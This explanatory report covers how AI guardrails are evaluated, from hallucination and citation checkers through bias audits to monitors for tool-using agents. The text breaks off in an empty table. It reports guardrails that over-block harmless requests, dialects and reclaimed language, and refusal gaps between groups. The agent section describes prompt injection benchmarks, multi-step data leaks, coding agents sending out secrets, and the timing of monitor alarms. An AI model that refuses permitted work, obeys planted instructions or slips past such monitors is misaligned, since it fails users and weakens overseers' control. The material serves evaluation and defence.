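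The trained detector was almost perfect on HaluEval but mediocre on natural errors. Chen and colleagues explain this with a map of the answers, where HaluEval's deliberately wrong answers sit apart from the right ones, while natural errors are mixed in with faithful answers. A detector can apparently learn to recognize deliberately wrong answers without comparing them with the source. A vendor's score on such errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a guardrail will work in use, especially if the vendor also trained it on them.

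F1 also makes the results on natural errors look better than they are, because it hides the judge's false-positive rate, which few companies would accept in a guardrail. The judge's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 29% of the faithful answers on TRIVIA+ and about 20% on RAGTruth, compared with 9% for the trained detector on RAGTruth.

All the detectors had lower F1 on long sources. The judge's F1 fell from 71.2% for sources under 1,000 characters to 62.1% for those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 72.5% to 50.4%. Part of the drop could come from a different share of errors among the long sources, which affects F1. But long sources are also harder for people. Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed, so each sentence received two to six votes.

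To find enough errors, TRIVIA+ kept only questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the correct answer. This filter may make subtle errors, such as a single wrong digit in an otherwise correct sentence, rarer in TRIVIA+ than in real use. AUROC differed little between answers with more and less overlap, but the comparison covered only the range of overlap that passed the filter.

### Checking citations

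A cited work may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests checks for the first problem, which are simpler because they require only the bibliographic record. Its benchmark has 2,526 references of the sort used in machine-learning papers, with 14 types of error, from invented identifiers to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference.

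Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references. The last column applies Bayes' rule to their recall and false positive rates.

| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 2% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
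| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

Among 1,000 references, 20 fabricated, GPT-5.1 would flag about 420, about 17 of them correctly. Each false flag means wrongly accusing an author of inventing a source, so someone would have to check all 420. Gemini's flags are correct four times as often, but it misses more than half of the fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finds nearly twice as many fabrications as Gemini but produces about three times as many flags, which may be reasonable for a conference with enough reviewers.

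Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's recall but also its false positive rate. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. They recommend flagging a reference only when it is missing from all of them. A better arrangement is to have a rule-based program check every reference first and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this combination had a recall of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, which gives a precision of about 35%. Kim and colleagues treat this performance as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

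The false positive rates are also unstable. GPT-5.1's rate rose to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent to be in its training data. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine references in May and 15.4% in September, even though Kim and colleagues used the same benchmark and model name both times.

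The ranking also depends on how a fabricated citation is defined. A reference that gives the wrong conference name for a real paper contradicts the record, but few people would call it fabricated. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such references as false positives, the rule-based program alone moved ahead of the two-stage combination.

### What the guardrail changes for the user

What users receive depends on what the guardrail does with a flag, as well as on the checker's recall and false positive rate. To measure the guardrail's effect, an operator can save a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, run those answers through the guardrail, and have people label the claims before and after. The answers should be saved because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The operator needs to count the unsupported claims that reach the user, the supported claims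 that the guardrail removes, and the answers that it withholds.

In a hypothetical test, a checker reviews 1,000 answers with five claims each, and 250 of the answers contain one unsupported claim. The checker flags 80% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones, and its errors are independent. One version of the guardrail deletes the flagged claims, and the other withholds any answer that contains a flagged claim.

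| | Guardrail off | Deletes flagged claims | Withholds flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims that reach the user | 250 | 50 | 33 |
| Supported claims lost | 0 | 475 | about 2,400 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 0 | about 524 |

Both versions use the same checker at the same threshold. Withholding whole answers stops 17 more unsupported claims than deletion does, but it also blocks more than half of all answers and about 1,900 more supported claims. Withholding could still be the right choice if the unsupported claims are likely to be doses. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, which the counts don't measure. Some answers are rightly withheld because the documents don't answer the question, so operators should count withheld answers separately for questions that the documents could have answered.

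When a guardrail triggers a rewrite, evaluators need to label the final text, because the new version may contain new errors. Repeated attempts also give the checker more chances to miss an error. If a checker misses 20% of wrong doses, and the model writes a wrong dose in each of three attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%, assuming the verdicts are independent.

The labels should not come from the guardrail's own checker. In the version that deletes flagged claims, about 1.2% of the claims that reach the user are unsupported, but the checker's labels would put the figure at zero because the guardrail has already removed every claim the checker flagged. Labels from a similar language model are little better. Chen and colleagues scored the same set of verdicts from one judge against human labels and against labels from a language model. The judge's F1 was 69.2% with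 the human labels and 92.9% with the model's labels.

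## How is bias reduction measured, and does the guardrail add bias of its own?

An assistant may give different advice to men and women, or answer questions with stereotypes about a religion. To measure whether a guardrail reduces this bias, an operator has to compare the assistant's outputs with the guardrail on and off. The operator also has to measure the guardrail's error rates for each group, because its mistakes may mostly affect people who write in a certain dialect or mention a certain group. A guardrail can do well on one test and badly on the other, for example by removing every stereotype from the answers while blocking customers who write in African American English.

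How well a guardrail recognises biased text is a separate matter. IBM's guardrail, Granite Guardian, has a category for social bias, and three people labelled each of 7,000 prompt-and-answer pairs for its training (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025, *Granite Guardian*). High recall in this category would not show that an assistant treats people equally, since the assistant could give one group less helpful answers without writing anything biased.

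### Changing only the group

A paired-prompt test uses two prompts that are identical except for the group they name. If the assistant treats them differently, the cause is either the group or chance. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) studies gender bias in language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. It swaps the patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies. It leaves out cases involving pregnancy or complaints such as ovarian and prostate conditions, because a swap would make them implausible. Other versions of the prompts change only the gender or only the name, to separate the two effects.

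The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the verdict changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), 18 models had flip rates of 5.41% to 12.95%. Part of a flip rate may be noise, because language models can change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Testers can measure this noise by repeating unchanged prompts. They also need to report the direction of the flips. If as many verdicts flip against women as against men, the average gap is zero even though individual verdicts depend on gender.

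Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether guardrails protect some groups less than others. They inserted 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as a request for an essay arguing that members of the group should not hold important jobs. Refusal was always the right response, so a lower refusal rate meant less protection. The three models they tested refused least often when the target was American, Canadian or French, and Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates. Among religious groups, refusal rates were highest for requests targeting Jews and Muslims and lowest for those targeting Taoists. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender, but the other models refused requests targeting transgender people more often than those targeting men or women.

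How a prompt signals group membership also matters. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that the tested models' safety behaviour changed more in response to explicit statements of identity than to dialect that hints at it. A test that only swaps group names therefore can't replace one that uses dialect.

Real requests rarely come in pairs, so auditors of live systems often compare outcomes across groups instead, such as the share of each group's loan applicants that an assistant recommends for approval. The difference between the shares is the demographic parity gap. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that estimating this gap takes many queries per group, which must represent the people the system serves. Even a precisely measured gap may partly reflect other differences between the applicants, which a paired test rules out.

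### Questions with a missing fact

BBQ, a 2022 set of about 58,000 questions by Parrish and colleagues, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. For example, a model might read that a grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a taxi on a phone, then have to say which of them had trouble using the phone. In the ambiguous condition, the text doesn't include the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". In the informed condition, an added sentence gives the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

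The bias score in the informed condition is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the answers lean neither way. A model that always answers correctly scores zero because the facts fit the stereotype in half of the cases. In the ambiguous condition, the same calculation is multiplied by the error rate:

s(ambiguous) = (1 − accuracy) × s

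A model that rarely guesses therefore gets a low score even if most of its guesses follow the stereotype.

Suppose a model without a guardrail answers "unknown" to 700 of 1,000 ambiguous questions. Of its 300 guesses, 210 follow the stereotype, so s = 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 and the ambiguous score is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The operator adds a guardrail that blocks 90% of questions that mention a social group, regardless of their other content, and the scorer counts a blocked question as "unknown".

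| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions: "unknown" or blocked | 700 | 970 |
| Ambiguous questions: stereotyped guesses | 210 | 21 |
| Ambiguous questions: other guesses | 90 | 9 |
| Bias score, ambiguous | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Correct answers to 1,000 informed questions | 900 | 90 |

The score falls by 90%, but 70% of the remaining guesses still follow the stereotype. The last row shows the problem, which is that the assistant now fails to answer questions whose answers are in the text. Any BBQ result for a guardrail should therefore include accuracy in the informed condition, preferably with separate figures for facts that fit the stereotype and facts that contradict it.

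### The guardrail on and off

Bias reduction is the difference between two measurements on the same cases:

bias reduction = bias with the guardrail off − bias with the guardrail on

Suppose an assistant treats the two prompts differently in 120 of 1,000 pairs without the guardrail and in 80 with it. The reduction is 4 percentage points. The interval depends on how individual pairs changed. If the guardrail fixed b = 50 pairs and made c = 10 others unequal, the standard error is

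√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(60 − 1.6) / 1,000 = 0.76 percentage points

and the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 points. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give 1.4 to 6.6 points. The paired calculation is more precise and also reveals the ten pairs that the guardrail made worse.

Khorramrouz and Levy tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with its adjustable safety filter off and with the filter set to block only content it rated highly likely to be unsafe. Ethiopians, Turks and Indians were among the most refused nationalities in both settings, so the filter did not create that pattern by itself. An auditor who tested the model only with the filter on could have blamed the filter for unequal treatment already present in the model.

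Paired tests have the same weakness as BBQ. A guardrail that blocks every mention of religion shows no gap between a question about a mosque's opening hours and one about a church's, but neither person gets an answer. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found that a real guardrail, WildGuard, behaves almost like this on posts from an existing dataset, IYKYK. Each post contains one of three slurs. Some uses are hateful and others are reclaimed, meaning that members of the targeted community use the word with pride or affection. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post for all three slurs, so its false positive gap between the communities was zero. Operators should therefore report the share of ordinary requests that receive a useful answer, for each group, alongside any bias score.

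### The same recall, twice the false alarms

To find bias in the guardrail itself, an operator calculates recall and the false positive rate for each group and subtracts one group's rates from the other's. Suppose two dialect groups each send 10,000 messages, 1% of them harmful.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
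| Harmless messages flagged | 99 of 9,900 | 198 of 9,900 | 297 of 19,800 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Precision | 47.6% | 31.3% | 37.7% |

Both groups get the same protection, but speakers of dialect B face twice the risk of a wrongful block. The 1.5% average does not show this difference. If speakers of dialect B sent only one message in 20, the overall rate would be 1.05%, and the difference would be almost impossible to notice.

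AUROC within a subgroup measures how well the guardrail ranks that group's harmful messages above its harmless ones. It can be perfect for each of two dialects while their false positive rates differ widely. If every message in dialect B scored 0.3 higher than a comparable one in dialect A, the ranking within each dialect would be unaffected, but far more harmless messages in dialect B could exceed a shared threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) therefore adds comparisons across groups. One compares harmless messages about a group with harmful messages from the rest of the data. A low AUROC on this comparison means that the harmless messages often score higher than the harmful ones.

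### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

In the example, halving dialect B's false positive rate would also equalise precision, but only because harmful messages are equally common in both dialects. Suppose 3% of the messages in dialect B are harmful instead of 1%, and the guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% for both dialects. Out of 10,000 messages in dialect B, it then flags 270 harmful and 97 harmless ones. Its precision is 73.6% in dialect B and still 47.6% in dialect A.

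Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, rearranged the definition of precision to show the general rule:

false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have different prevalences but the same precision and recall, their false positive rates must differ. The guardrail would have to flag 3.1% of harmless messages in dialect B to bring precision there down to 47.6% with the same recall. Reaching that precision with the false positive rate kept at 1% would require recall to fall to 29%. Unless the guardrail catches nothing, all three measures can match only if the prevalences are equal or there are no false positives.

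Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, harmful cases have the same average score in both groups, and harmless cases do too. All three can hold only if harmful cases are equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect. Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

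People who prioritize equal error rates argue that someone who has written nothing harmful should face the same risk of being blocked whatever dialect they use, and that it is unfair to raise that risk because of what other speakers of that dialect write. People who prioritize calibration and precision argue that two messages with the same probability of harm should get the same treatment, as they do under a single cost-based threshold. Separate thresholds would let one message through and block the other, and would raise the total expected cost of errors. They also require the operator to know each person's group, and the law may restrict using that information this way.

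Another standard, demographic parity, requires the guardrail to flag each group's messages at the same rate. It is easy to audit because it needs no labels for harm. But if harmful messages are more common in one group, it forces the guardrail to miss more harm in that group or block more harmless messages in the other. Some researchers prefer to measure the error rate of the worst-served group instead of the gap between groups, because an operator can close the gap by raising the error rates of the other groups.

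Equal error rates seem the better priority for a guardrail that blocks messages automatically, because a wrongful block harms the sender, who often cannot appeal. Precision matters more if a flag only sends the message to a reviewer. The measured prevalence may also be wrong. If 1% of the messages in a dialect are harmful and annotators wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the measured prevalence is about 2%, which may make an unequal false positive rate look justified.

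A better detector reduces the conflict. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% in both groups, precision would be 90% at a prevalence of 1% and 97% at a prevalence of 3%, a gap of about 6 points instead of 26.

### From identity terms to dialects

Researchers found these problems in classifiers long before language models became guardrails. Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, showed that a classifier can wrongly learn to treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of toxicity when the word appears disproportionately in abusive training examples. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The labels were part of the cause, because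 annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services with queries from 2024 and found that they still had similar faults. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were harmful, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. In one dataset, OpenAI's service was much better at separating harmful from harmless comments about Latino people (AUROC 0.87) than about LGBTQIA+ people (0.72). Both figures are "pinned" AUROCs, which are calculated by mixing each group's comments with an equal number from the whole dataset.

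Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that error gaps between groups are evidence of bias only if the labels are valid and the groups' cases are equally difficult. To avoid both assumptions, they also swapped identity terms in otherwise unchanged neutral sentences.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) applied the paired method to dialects. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts, 2,216 of them harmful, in five dialects of English, then tested three filters.

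| Dialect | NSFW-T, false positive rate | LatentGuard, false positive rate | OpenAI Moderation, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

No dialect does worst on every filter. Jamaican English has the lowest false positive rate on NSFW-T and the lowest recall on OpenAI's service. LatentGuard also caught more harmful prompts in African American English than in Standard American English (52.4% against 37.3%). Flagging a harmful prompt is correct, though Kim and colleagues call this difference over-flagging. The doubled false positive rate for African American English is better evidence that LatentGuard harms speakers of the dialect.

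To check whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text in general, the researchers added enough random typos to the standard prompts to change their numerical representation by about as much as the dialect did. Typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points. No native speakers checked the translations, though, and the harmless Chicano prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, hardly more than the 0.56 between two different prompts from the same category. A second model translated the prompts back, and automatic scorers found little change in toxicity or meaning, but some of the 28-point increase may come from the translation rather than the dialect.

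Kim and colleagues also trained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T on Standard American English alone. Its accuracy was 95% on average but 68% for the worst-served group. When 1% of the training examples were dialect prompts, the average false positive gap fell from 11.5 points to 0.1. A filter for real messages will probably need more dialect examples, because the harmless and harmful prompts in the experiment came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart.

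### Reclaimed words and mentions of identity

Chance and Chang's audit used 300 posts to test whether guardrails can distinguish reclaimed uses of a slur from other uses. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. The audit measured agreement between the systems and these labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly all the scores were negative.

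Part of this failure comes from missing information. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but a guardrail that receives only the text can't determine this. WildGuard is also meant for chatbot requests, not social media posts. Its results show that it is unsuitable for moderating such posts, but they don't measure how often it blocks reclaimed language in chatbot requests.

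Adding an exception for reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy raised its F1 score for detecting reclaimed use from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to lower scores for all posts rather than better judgement. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for hateful ones, so the guardrail may have become slightly better at telling them apart. It also became more likely to miss abuse.

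Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guardrails on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin.

| Guardrail | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These are flag rates, so they count correct flags as well as false positives. The comparison includes only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, and one of those filters searches for sexual words. If sexual advertising mentions women more often than men, a guardrail that correctly flags it will also show a gap in flag rates between the two.

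Two students judged whether 500 of the sentences should be removed from a model's training data, and they would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. The share of flags that are false alarms in use could differ, because the students were judging training data and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed. The audit shows that guardrails flag mentions of these groups unequally, but measuring how much of that is error requires labels for each group.

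### Languages and regions

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 11 languages. The study used hateful statements without slurs or profanity, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote it to condemn it. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems, but the study tested other developers' open models on public data.

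| Language | Qwen3Guard (8 billion): harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guardrails miss more hate in Hindi than in any of the other 10 languages. They also have their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, so an audit that reported only false positives would rank it as the best-treated language. AUROC in Hindi was 0.54 for both, close to guessing, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 in English. The harmless sentences are hard negatives, so the false positive rates are far higher than ordinary traffic would produce. Neither model was designed mainly to detect hate speech.

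The gap between languages was wider in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard than in the smallest version. The average AUROC in nine of the languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

HaloGuard has the opposite fault of flagging too much harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller version misses less harm in every other language group than in English, but both versions flag far more harmless text in the languages of India and Southeast Asia. The developers attribute this to a lack of safety examples in those languages. Averaged across languages, the smaller version flagged 23.9% of harmless text, and a version about five times as large flagged 19.2%. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also found that guardrails scored highest in English, and it warns that English results overstate their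 performance in other languages.

Communities that share a language can use it differently, and a guardrail can misjudge prompts as a result. TWGuard, the Taiwanese guardrail, is a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on 16,267 local prompts. The training raised recall on the Taiwanese test set from 56.4% to 94.0% and cut the false positive rate from 2.6% to 0.2%. Roughly 69% of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 had missed were gossip-style questions, a common format on Taiwanese forums that can make an insult look like a request for information. In Qwen3Guard's strict mode, 18 of its 21 false alarms concerned politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

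The training and test prompts came from the same pool, which favours TWGuard over guardrails that weren't trained on this material. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the other guardrails work poorly for Taiwan than that TWGuard would do as well on new kinds of prompts. Local training may not need much data, though. Chu and colleagues achieved a recall of 97.7% and a false positive rate of 1.7% with only 1,078 examples.

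The language of a policy can also change a guardrail's verdict. Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source AI tools, wrote guardrail policies in English and Farsi for assistants that advise refugees. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that guardrails scored identical policies differently in the two languages and often approved claims they could not check. Mozilla.ai then gave language model judges access to tools such as web search and had 35 conference participants compare verdicts with and without the tools. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time. Because participants chose their own scenarios, this figure describes a demonstration and does not estimate accuracy. It also does not show whether the tools reduce the difference between languages.

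### Small groups and missing data

When an audit compares many groups, the gap between the best and the worst is misleading. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with an identical error rate of 10% and 100 test cases each. Chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. With 400 cases each, the average was still 4.6 points. Resampling the data, the usual way to put an interval around such a gap, also fails because the gap can never be negative. They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times and checking how often a gap as large as the observed one appears.

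An audit with about 200 cases per language has an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the rest. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per language. For the dialects in the worked example, distinguishing a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2% with the same reliability would take about 2,300 harmless messages per group. If 1% of messages are harmful, comparing recall on 200 harmful messages per group would take a sample of 20,000 messages from each.

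Testing combinations of identities multiplies the number of cases needed. A guardrail may have equal error rates for men and women, and for two dialects, yet still flag women who write in one of the dialects more often than anyone else. Khorramrouz and Levy tested 24 combinations and found that groups with low refusal rates often had much higher ones when the prompt added another identity, such as when it specified transgender Americans instead of Americans. Their 5 genders, 10 religions and 21 nationalities would form 1,050 three-part combinations, and testing each with 200 harmful cases would take 210,000 cases. Auditors have to choose the combinations that matter most in their service, preferably before they look at the results.

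Many operators don't know their users' race, religion or dialect. They can ask volunteers, use paired prompts, or infer the group from names or writing style. Inference errors tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. If the inferred dialect is wrong for 20% of messages in each of two equally large groups, false positive rates of 1% and 2% appear as 1.2% and 1.8%, assuming that dialect errors and false positives are unrelated. They may well be related, because the messages with the most obvious dialect features are the easiest to identify and possibly also the most likely to trigger the guardrail. In that case, the measured gap could be larger than the real one.

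### Which differences count as bias?

Some differences in how guardrails treat groups are deliberate. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 17 regulatory documents in 13 language settings, with separate rules for France and French-speaking Canada. If a request breaks the rules in only one place, a guardrail that gives the same verdict everywhere will be wrong in at least one place. But the local rules may themselves be unfair. Chu and colleagues note that questions about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Singapore and Taiwan. A gay user in the stricter place could reasonably call the result discriminatory.

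People also disagree about whether protecting groups equally means refusing at the same rate for each. Khorramrouz and Levy treat any difference in refusal rates as bias, including the higher rates for transgender people. One could argue that stricter blocking is justified for frequently attacked groups because hateful essays about them do more damage. That argument supports extra care in doubtful cases, but it does not justify writing a clearly hateful essay about French people, since refusing that request too would not weaken protection for anyone else.

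People disagree about what equal treatment means for reclaimed words. A rule that treats a word the same way whoever writes it blocks affectionate uses along with attacks. A rule based on the author's identity can tell them apart, but it needs sensitive personal data and allows one person to write a sentence that another can't. The surrounding conversation is sometimes enough to tell them apart without that data, for example when the person addressed replies in the same friendly tone. A guardrail that scores each message separately can't use that evidence.

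## How is a guardrail measured when the AI is an agent that uses tools?

An agent that handles a refund may look up the order, read the customer's email, check the refund policy and send a payment. Each tool call and its result make up one step, and the record of all the steps in a task is a trajectory. A guardrail can judge a single step, the trajectory so far, or the whole trajectory after the task ends.

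Some harm is visible only across several steps. Opening a customer list is routine, and so is emailing a file to an outside address, but together they may leak the list. *Unsafer in Many Turns* reports that agents became substantially less safe when harmful tasks were spread over several turns of conversation. To catch such harm, a guardrail needs to see the earlier steps as well as the current one. Judging the whole trajectory uses the most evidence, but by then the agent has already sent the file. A check before each tool call comes in time but has to be fast. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) consider guardrails that reason at length too slow to be practical for this.

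### How false alarms add up

Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. If its errors were independent, the share of harmless 50-step tasks with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

Keeping that share to 1% would require a false positive rate of 0.02% per step. In practice, false alarms are rarely independent, because a task that triggers one often triggers several. With a 1% rate per step, the share of interrupted tasks could range from 1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no task has more than one. Operators therefore have to measure the share of interrupted tasks directly.

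Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, avoid the problem by setting the threshold on tasks instead of steps. After each step, their monitor estimates the probability that the task will end in failure, usually within a fixed number of further steps. They run it on a reference set of successful tasks, keep only the highest score from each task, and apply the conformal formula for a false alarm budget to those scores. For WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the reference set has 136 successful tasks. With a budget of 10%,

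k = ⌈137 × 0.9⌉ = 124

so the threshold lies just above the 124th lowest of the 136 scores. A new successful task from the same source exceeds it with a probability of at most 13/137, or 9.5%. The errors within a task can be related in any way, since each task contributes only one number.

Like any conformal limit, this one holds only on average. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the monitor raised an alarm in 10.8% to 13.1% of successful tasks, depending on how far ahead it predicted. Chance could explain the excess over the limit, because the reference and test sets each had only 718 successful tasks. Huang and colleagues did not test the monitor on unfamiliar tasks or agents, where the limit might not hold.

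PrefixGuard predicts failure, which is different from harm. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail tasks against five rules, such as where a refund may go, and found violations in 21. Those 21 would count as harmless in a reference set of successful tasks. An operator who wants to detect harm needs a reference set that people have checked for harm.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

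An alarm on the last step counts fully toward recall. One comparison method in Huang and colleagues' study caught every failed task on three of their four benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the task's steps were left when its alarm came. PrefixGuard had lower recall, but the share of steps left averaged 15% to 39% across all failed tasks and prediction ranges.

*StepShield* measures the timing of alarms relative to the first harmful step. Its early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful trajectories in which the first alarm comes at that step or up to three steps later. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first harmful step to the first alarm. A negative gap means that at least some alarms came before the first harmful step, but a few very early alarms can be enough to make the average negative. The judge in the next table has a negative gap even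 though 93% of its alarms came at or after the first harmful step.

The comparison tested four guardrails on 108 trajectories in which a coding agent did something harmful, such as sending out secret data, and 108 in which it did the same kind of task properly. The last column of the table shows the share of all harmful trajectories that the guardrail caught in time, calculated by multiplying recall by the early intervention rate.

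| Guardrail | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 | 20% |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 | 2% |
| Language model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 | 85% |
| Patterns, with the judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 | 30% |

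The guardrail with 847 patterns has good recall, but it flagged harmless trajectories almost as often as harmful ones. Its patterns match code that is common in ordinary programming. At the benchmark's prevalence of 8.1%, 91% of its alerts would be false. Its timing was also no better than raising an alarm at a random step, which would give an early intervention rate of 24%.

*StepShield* concludes that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, but a test of two rule-based guardrails can't support a conclusion that broad. A rule that checks a proposed refund against the account's state, like those in *LEANGUARD*, uses much more information than a list of suspicious phrases does.

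The three-step window is also too long for some tools. In this test, the guardrail checks each action before the agent carries it out, so an alarm at the first harmful step can prevent the harm. An alarm one step later still counts as early, even if the first harmful step erased a database. For tools with irreversible effects, operators should count only alarms at the first harmful step.

Even the judge's false positive rate would grow on longer tasks. Trajectories in the dataset average about 13 steps, so a rate of 5.6% per trajectory corresponds to about 0.4% per step if errors are independent. At that rate, the judge would interrupt about 20% of harmless 50-step tasks.

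### Tasks completed and harm done

A timely alarm is useful only if it stops the harm and lets the agent finish its legitimate work. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, measure both by running live agents in simulated email, chat, travel and banking software. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Each attack case combines a user's task with a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in data the agent will read. The benchmark reports three figures:

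- Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A program calculates these figures from the state of the software after the agent finishes, for example by checking whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues don't use a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

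In 2024 tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%. Those models are now obsolete, but an operator can still use the same method to compare an agent's results with its guardrail on and off.

A guardrail that requires human approvals also takes up people's time. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20-action tasks under different rules for which actions needed a check or a person's approval. All the rules in the next table used the same amount of computation.

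| Rule for choosing actions to check | Tasks with a seriously harmful action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
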